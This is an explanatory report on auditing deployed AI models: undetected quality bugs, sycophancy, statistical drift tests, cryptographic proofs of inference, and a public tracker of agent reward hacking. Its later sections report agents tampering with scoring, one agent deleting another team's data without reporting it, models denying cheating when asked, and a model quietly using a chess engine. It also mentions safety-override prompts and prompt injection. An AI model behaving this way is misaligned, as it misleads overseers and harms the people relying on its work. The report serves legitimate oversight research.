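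The first bug sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its machines sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

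The second bug came from a faulty setting on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, or code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected how the model chose its next token (a word or part of one). A language model calculates a probability for every possible token and then picks from the likeliest. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the likeliest token sometimes vanished from the list, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second, deeper bug. That bug appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, and switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet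 4, but they undid the August change there as a precaution.

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and opened an investigation only late in the month, when they became more frequent and did not stop. On 9 September, five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic told customers about two bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and credited detailed reports from the community with helping to isolate them.

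### Why Anthropic's tests showed nothing

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The company says these missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and can still complete a long task. It also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

By a rough calculation, a benchmark could have revealed little in the early weeks. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a healthy model gets 80% of them right. Chance typically moves the score by a little over one percentage point. In the early weeks, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the score would have fallen by about 0.6 points even if every misrouted answer was wrong. At the peak of 16%, it would have fallen by about 3 points if misrouted answers were a quarter less likely to be right. A tester could have noticed that drop, but only by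 testing during those hours and through the same servers as the customers.

Behavioural monitoring could have caught the second bug almost at once, because a simple program can count Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic has since added such a check. Monitoring would have had a fair chance of catching the first bug after 29 August, but very little chance before then, and would have caught the third only by luck. The result would also have depended on which cloud service the auditor used. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so an auditor who reached Claude through Google would have certified it as healthy throughout.

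Interviewing staff would not have uncovered any of the bugs, because the staff did not know about them, but it could have revealed the conditions that let the bugs last. An assessor could have asked whether Anthropic ran its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers used (it did not), and how engineers would connect a wave of complaints with a particular change. The company says it had no clear way to do this, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules, which an earlier audit might well have praised, made the search harder because engineers generally could not read the conversations that had gone wrong unless the user had sent them in as feedback.

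### Whether the fixes worked

OpenAI did start to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report, gives the last version of GPT-4o a score of 0.145 on an offline test and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned what its graders count as flattery. The fall in real conversations is better evidence than the offline score, but OpenAI made both measurements itself.

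Users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it friendlier. In a notice that a customer copied into a forum post called *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company promised touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It could not have said this in April, because it had no test for sycophancy then. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, among other things.

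These tests cover faults that OpenAI already knows about, but *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that the company did not know about. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to answers that did not use that personality. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Staff investigated because users found the model overfamiliar and a safety researcher had noticed the creatures, but they found the cause only after the release of GPT-5.4 the following March. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and developed the same habit. The goblins were harmless, but the mechanism resembled that of April 2025, in that a reward for style changed the model in a way that no existing test showed.

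In August 2026, OpenAI faced a more direct test of its promise to block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% in the previous default model to 90.1% in the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate why the results disagreed. This fits poorly with its May 2025 commitment to act on warning signs even when A/B tests look good. The decision was still better than the earlier one in two respects, because the online experiments looked for harmful answers instead of popularity and OpenAI published the conflicting results. An assessor would want to know how many conversations about self-harm those experiments included, because a small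 trial can easily miss a change in something rare.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block use even by its own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links the tighter controls to the Hugging Face incident and the model's hacking ability, so the controls are weak evidence that the company had learned from the flattery episode.

Anthropic promised in 2025 to build more sensitive tests and to run them continuously on the systems its customers used. Seven months later it had to explain a second decline. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes to its programming tool in the spring of 2026:

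- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the code did so at every later turn, and Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
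- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic's tests again did not reproduce the problems at first, and users supplied the examples that led to the causes. The new faults were in a different place, so the fixes of 2025 had not exactly failed. These faults affected the programming tool but not the API, so continuous tests of the model through the API would not have detected them, whether Anthropic or an outside auditor had run the tests. Anthropic promised to test every change to the tool's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the public version.

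Automated monitoring has had successes too. In June 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it because monitoring tools had detected more answers with flagged content. The update was meant only to improve the length of answers. OpenAI already had a filter counting flagged content in real traffic, but it had no equivalent for flattery or misrouted requests.

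### What users' reports are worth as evidence

User complaints led to the discovery of both 2025 faults and most later ones. Users try far more things than any test covers, on the exact system the company sells, and they notice problems nobody thought to measure. For an auditor, complaints are the cheapest post-market evidence about AI.

Complaints that a model has got worse are also unreliable. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* records a notice in which Anthropic confirmed a fault of 56.5 hours in Opus 4.1. Willison thought the notice worth recording because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. A company would waste a lot of time investigating every complaint, but it loses people's trust if it dismisses them all. In April 2026 some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and one said they did not trust that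 the company had found every issue.

The worse problem in the flattery case is that people do not complain about a fault they enjoy. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in training helped cause the sycophancy, and users' approval then hid it in the A/B test. The emails Altman received in March were enthusiastic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how much harm any one version did, but many of those people had trusted the chatbot and gone back to it daily. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of distress.

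Complaints are most useful when someone turns them into measurements. Anthropic's engineers used customer reports to narrow down where each bug was, and OpenAI counted mentions of goblins after people had remarked on them. OpenAI now also tests its models for factual errors on past conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. An outside auditor could do the same, but the complaints, the ratings and the conversations behind them belong to the company. Without access to them, an auditor has to rely on what users post in public, and the users who complain most there are not necessarily the worst affected.

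## Testing through the API whether a model has changed

An outsider who can't see a company's logs, complaints or model weights can still send the model questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. The aim is to detect drift, a change in a deployed system's behaviour since its assessment, whether or not anyone intended or announced the change. The main difficulty is that language models choose each token partly at random, so even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently.

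### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seven kinds of task, from writing code to medical licensing questions. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less well to requests to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 did much better on this task in June than in March. Chen and colleagues concluded that language models need continuous monitoring.

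In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to the many readers who took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. They distinguished capability from behaviour, since a model may have an ability and still not show it in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which companies don't repeat for an update.

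Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the prime number test. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) recounts that all 500 numbers in the data they examined were primes. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so a change in how the model guessed looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

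Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the design of the test, but guessing may not explain the whole drop. The study's abstract now gives accuracy on primes and composites together, which fell from 84% to 51% in June. A model that always answers "composite", or always "prime", would score 50% on an even mix, which fits the June result but not the earlier 84%. Both sides agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability, which is still a fault for a business whose software sends a fixed prompt.

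An auditor can avoid some of this argument by first checking only whether the answers have changed, and judging later whether they got worse.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the first question as a two-sample problem, a standard task in statistics. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects answers, with the same settings, from a reference, P, and the API under test, Q. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same API on an earlier date. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, P and Q give each possible answer with the same probability. A good test has a low chance of rejecting this hypothesis when it is true (a false alarm) and a high chance of rejecting it when it is false (the test's power).

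Counting identical answers would not work. Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are vastly more possible 50-token answers than anyone could collect, and two samples from the same model may have no answer in common. Gao and colleagues therefore measured partial resemblance, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

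MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two answers from the API, and E means the average over all such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple kernel, based on the Hamming distance, that counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If P and Q are the same, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the MMD differs from zero only by chance.

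Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "the cat sat down", "the cat lay down" and "the cat sat still", and the API answers with "a cat sat down", "a dog sat down" and "a dog lay down". If we count words instead of tokens, two reference answers match in 2.67 positions on average, as do two API answers, while a reference answer and an API answer match in 1.56. The statistic is 2.67 + 2.67 − 2 × 1.56 = 2.22.

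A permutation test shows whether 2.22 is unusually high:

1. Put all six answers in one pile and ignore where they came from.
2. Deal them at random into two groups of three and calculate the statistic again.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of deals that give a statistic at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the two models are the same, the real grouping should look like any other. In this example there are 20 possible groupings, and only the real one and its mirror image reach 2.22, so p = 0.1. Six answers are too few to bring p below the usual limit of 0.05, however different the two models are. With ten answers from each source there are 184,756 possible groupings, and much smaller differences can be detected.

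Because the test compares answers position by position, two different distributions can in principle have a Hamming MMD of zero, and the test would miss the difference. Other kernels can detect any difference given enough answers, but Gao and colleagues found them weaker on small samples.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on five open models that they had altered by watermarking or by quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory. The test used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages and answers of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 in all, and a false alarm rate of 5%, its median power was 77.4%, so in a typical case it would miss an altered model nearly one time in four. It was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32 to 16 bits, but they regard 16 bits as commonly accepted.

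The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Auditors may therefore be able to notice retraining even if they don't know what it was for.

### Eleven of 31 commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models and run by one of nine companies. They compared the answers with those from Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and counted a difference only if the endpoint matched neither. They lowered the false alarm rate to 1% and repeated each test on ten samples. An endpoint failed if at least half of the repeats rejected the null hypothesis.

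Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. An audit on one kind of task cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, and Perplexity's answers seemed less varied. At the time of writing, only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. A provider could also fail the test by mishandling the settings by mistake, so a failure does not show dishonesty.

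A larger MMD does not necessarily mean a worse model either. On a set of programming problems, MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints. Some pairs of endpoints got almost every problem wrong but gave different wrong answers, so their MMD was high even though their scores were close.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to give access to well-known companies' models. It reports that one reseller's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from those of the official models. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a provider, because the result covers only the sampled questions.

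### Rank-based tests and token probabilities

A provider that receives the same prompt ten times may realise that someone is testing it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the API and generates 100 more on a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are to that copy, and records where the API's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If too many of the API's answers rank near one end or in the middle, this suggests a different model.

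Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly replaced a share of its answers, from none to all, with those of an altered model, and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score 1. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rank-based test scored 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21, with the same number of API calls. Against a hidden prompt that told a model to ignore its safety rules, the rank-based test scored about 0.86 to 0.90 and the MMD test 0.75 to 0.82. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

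A very small difference can set off an alarm. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The missing space did not trigger the rank-based test, but that test needs a trusted copy of the model, so an outside auditor can't use it on Claude or GPT without the company's help.

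*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the log probabilities some APIs return with the text of an answer. These show how likely the model considered each of the top candidates for the next token. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. They vary slightly between requests, partly because servers process many customers' requests together, so the auditor averages them over several requests and uses a permutation test to compare the averages. One token can be enough because retraining or compressing a model usually changes all its weights, which affects even its response to a meaningless prompt.

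| Test | Requests to the API | What else the auditor needs | Published cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts | Answers from a reference | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year for hourly sampling | Trivial differences in formatting can set it off |
| Rank-based test | One answer to each of 100 ordinary prompts | A trusted copy of the model | Not published | Works only where the auditor can run the model |
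| Log-probability tracking | One token in reply to "x" | An API that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling | Many APIs do not return them |

The yearly costs are Chauvin and colleagues' estimates at GPT-4.1 prices. In their experiments on small open models, log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected when they removed one weight in 1,024, whereas Model Equality Testing did so only when they removed half. LoRA was hard to detect with any of the methods. It is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes to the model.

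Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. There was no independent record to confirm the changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. None of the 37 suspected changes was on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, but the monitoring ended before most of the year in which Facchini saw GPT-4.1's behaviour shift.

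This method depends on log probabilities, which companies can stop returning. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. In September 2025 OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible there. OpenAI did not add this requirement to its own API.

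### Two false alarms a day

When tests are cheap, auditors may be tempted to run many of them. Suppose an auditor runs 200 a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the model never changes, the auditor will still get an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the tests are independent, 87% of days will have at least one. Under live certification, each false alarm could wrongly flag a certificate.

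Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, 200 endpoints would have about 170 a year. Even if daily tests caught all of them, there would be roughly four false alarms for each real change.

The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues did this when they combined results from three tasks. For 200 tests, the limit for each falls from 1% to 0.005%, and the auditor can expect one false alarm every hundred days. But a real change must then produce a much stronger signal on a single day to be detected, so the auditor may not notice it for a long time.

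A sequential test shortens the wait by accumulating evidence over several days. One of the oldest is CUSUM, from 1954, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as a possible improvement to their method. Suppose a test's daily score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when nothing has changed. Each day the auditor adds the score to a running total, subtracts 1, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. An alarm sounds when the total passes 4.2. With 200 such totals, there is again about one false alarm every hundred days.

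The table shows the average number of daily tests before an alarm, for changes that raise the score by one, two or three standard deviations. The figures hold if chance variation follows a bell curve.

| Size of the change | 1% limit (two false alarms a day) | 0.005% limit (one in 100 days) | Running total (about one in 100 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 11 days | 520 days | 29 days |
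| 2 standard deviations | 2.7 days | 34 days | 5 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.3 days | 5.4 days | 2.7 days |

The strict daily limit is almost useless for detecting a small change. The running total is much better, but it still takes a month, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The auditor can also make each test more sensitive by collecting more answers, which costs more money but takes no more time.

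Another option is to keep the 1% limit and repeat every test that raises an alarm, using fresh answers from both sources. This reduces false alarms from two a day to about one every fifty days. But a real change must now be detected twice, so a test with 75% power would confirm it on the first attempt only 56% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues set a very strict threshold for reporting changes in their live monitoring. With 189 endpoints compared every hour, a 1% error rate would have produced about 45 false alarms a day. They reported a change only when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They also compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next, so the full effect of a change could take a day to appear. The method's sensitivity to one step of fine-tuning was measured in laboratory experiments and probably does not carry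 over to a threshold this strict. It is therefore more likely that the monitoring missed real changes than that the 37 suspected changes were false alarms.

### What the tests can miss

A statistically clear change may have no effect on safety. The missing space in the Mistral test is an extreme example, but a new type of chip or a shorter system prompt can also alter a model's answers harmlessly. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish an infrastructure change from a new model. Chauvin and colleagues think it should serve as a cheap first alarm, followed by a fuller investigation. In a living audit, auditors would then repeat the safety tests that supported the original finding.

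Missing a harmful change is the more dangerous error. Suppose someone changes a model so that it behaves harmfully on one prompt in 10,000. An auditor who sends 250 random prompts has only a 2.5% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a single odd answer would barely move the statistic. If the change came from retraining, it might still show up in unrelated answers, as the fine-tuning experiments suggest. But a filter or routing rule that acts only on certain subjects would leave all other answers unchanged. Auditors therefore also need targeted tests of the behaviour they are worried about, such as help with cyberattacks. Faults that affect only a small share of requests, such as the misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025, are hard to find for a similar reason.

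An auditor who tests a model through the API may also be testing the wrong product. Chauvin and colleagues note that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI attributed two of these incidents to rogue employees and one to a bad update. An auditor who tested Grok only through the API would probably have missed the changes, because they were made to the version on X. Models that a company uses only internally have no public API, so outsiders can't test them without the company's permission.

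A provider that recognises the auditor's requests can send them to the correct model and give everyone else a cheaper one. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary-looking prompts, which are much harder to recognise, but they did not try their test against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. Hiding the auditor's account and payment details would also help. Evaluation awareness, in which the model itself detects that it may be under test, would remain a separate problem.

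When a model's weights are secret, comparing its API with its own past can show that it has changed since the reference answers were collected, but not that those answers came from the model in the company's safety report. An auditor with inside access could solve this problem by collecting the reference answers during the original assessment, from the version being assessed.

### Proving which model answered

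Statistical tests can show that a secret model substitution is unlikely, and a cryptographic proof can rule it out for a particular answer if the provider produces one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic had earlier committed publicly to building such a prototype, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's page *AViD Workshop 2026*. The page also mentions that these proofs can help developers guard against insiders who tamper with a model in use.

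The provider publishes a commitment, a file that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It can then generate a proof that a given answer came from the committed model. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without running the model. If an auditor obtained the commitment while testing the model, later proofs would show that customers were getting the same weights. Abraham and Bucknall could not establish that customers were getting the tested model at any of the nine providers they studied.

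Anthropic and its academic and industry partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to create and covers roughly 16 million requests. It also reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

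This is a big improvement. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours on a smaller machine to generate a proof for 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

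FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model, so no company is likely to prove every answer. Proving one answer in a thousand would add only about 7% to 9% to the computing bill. If 1% of answers came from a different model, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it. This works only if the provider is committed to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling to the computation itself. The provider commits to the whole computation, and the checker examines random parts of it instead of requiring a full proof.

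The prototype also differs technically from a commercial service. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic (*Sable*, 2026), while companies normally run their models with floating-point numbers, which can round differently. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but does not promise that the protocol, the paper and the working code match exactly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a system that produces proofs for models as companies actually serve them, including their floating-point arithmetic and hidden prompts. *Sable* describes a simpler proof for auditors, but it suits only models with published weights, because about 20,000 such proofs would reveal the weights of a model whose weights are secret.

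Auditors who can run the model themselves have cheaper options. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which can reveal an unauthorised change. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker can repeat a calculation and reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly, so any mismatch indicates a real difference. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, and if the model is secret, the auditor would need access to its weights or a secure place to run them.

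None of these methods shows that a model is safe. They would enforce only the first condition of the hypothetical certificate, that customers get the version the auditors examined. The other conditions need different checks. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests.

Certificates signed by hardware can cover more of the system. Some chips can certify which code they are running, and an auditor can compare this with a published fingerprint of the approved code. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI is testing a service based on this technology. But Miller also describes an experiment in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on such protected hardware.

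## Gray Swan's tracker of agent misbehaviour and models that recognise tests

Learning how a model behaves, and not only which model is answering, requires giving it tasks and watching what it does. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety and security, began publishing such results for many developers' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, on subjects from chemical weapons to sycophancy, and 78 reports on individual models.

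### What the cheating test measures

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself) passes a task's checks without achieving the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

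A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with published weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
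| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models with the same average score can behave very differently. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs whatever the task. A customer could avoid the first model's weakness by not using that model for one type of work. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so readers can look for such patterns.

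Gray Swan tests each new release and keeps a dated list of changes to the site, but the front page gives no schedule for retesting a model that is already listed. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and OpenAI's models lead the cheating table. None of this suggests that the scores are wrong, but an auditor relying on them would want to read the conflict-of-interest policy.

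### What a public comparison can tell an auditor

Comparing models on the same tasks makes it harder for a company with a poor score to argue that some cheating is unavoidable. An auditor can point to a competitor's model that rarely cheats and ask what the two companies did differently.

Auditors can also use the scores to tell when an old finding needs rechecking. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which now answers requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, has the worst score in the table. An auditor who had approved a product built on the older model would have good reason to retest the product.

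However, testing models only at release can miss later updates. The tracker includes a sycophancy benchmark, but OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o when an April 2025 update made the model more flattering, so a tracker that waits for new releases could have missed the change.

There is no single ranking of safe models. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

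A model's score can change a great deal with the instructions it gets, and it also depends on the type of task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) covers 22 models run on 23 hacking exercises, with all 1,518 records checked. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the ordinary prompt. The rate was 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more when warned. A business that writes its own instructions may therefore see a quite different rate from the published one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

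Testers also have to decide what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as requiring the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra didn't use the program in any of five games. Using the program in the first test might have been dishonest, or it might have been a reasonable reading of a vague rule by a model trained to use tools, but the failure to disclose it is harder to excuse.

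Even with a clear rule, someone has to recognise a violation. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark builds known opportunities to cheat into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This method counts those cases more reliably, but it can't detect other kinds of cheating.

The tracker's score may also be a poor guide to agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company could therefore invalidate a finding about cheating by moving from single agents to teams, even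 if it kept the same model.

The scores also can't show whether a developer knew about the cheating before the release, or who decided to go ahead.

### How many runs it takes to find a rare failure

The best scores are low enough for chance to matter. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would do 125 runs, and Astra's 0.8% would mean it cheated once. The actual runs must be more numerous or less evenly distributed, because scores such as 4.1% don't correspond to a whole number of cheats in 125. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

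At that sample size, chance could easily explain the gap between Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%), but not the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7.

A perfect score would leave uncertainty too. Suppose a model cheats with probability p in each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no cheating in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

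(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 125 clean runs the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.4%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. An auditor would need about 30,000 runs with no failures to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

Such rates matter because companies use agents for so many tasks. If agents did a million tasks a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, they would cheat on 8,000 tasks a day.

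A living audit also has to detect when a rate goes up. Suppose the auditor knows that the old rate, p₀, was 0.8% and wants to notice if the new rate, p₁, is 1.6%. With a 5% two-sided error rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the usual formula is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The two square roots are 0.089 and 0.125, so the numerator is about 0.0785. Dividing that by 0.008², or 0.000064, gives roughly 1,200 runs. Detecting a smaller rise, to 1.2%, would take about 4,400 runs.

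These figures are optimistic because they assume the auditor knows the old rate exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from an earlier round of tests, each round needs about 2,900 runs to detect the same doubling. With 125 runs and a known starting rate, the rate would have to rise to about 4.4%, more than five times its old level, for the auditor to have an 80% chance of noticing the change.

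Repeating the same scenarios is also less informative than the formula assumes, since an agent that cheats once in a scenario is likely to cheat there again. New scenarios would help more, but people have to write them. Agent tests also cost far more than checks of a model's identity, so an auditor may be unable to afford 1,200 runs after every update. The auditor could then use quick tests to catch large changes and larger samples to test for the failures that would do the most harm.

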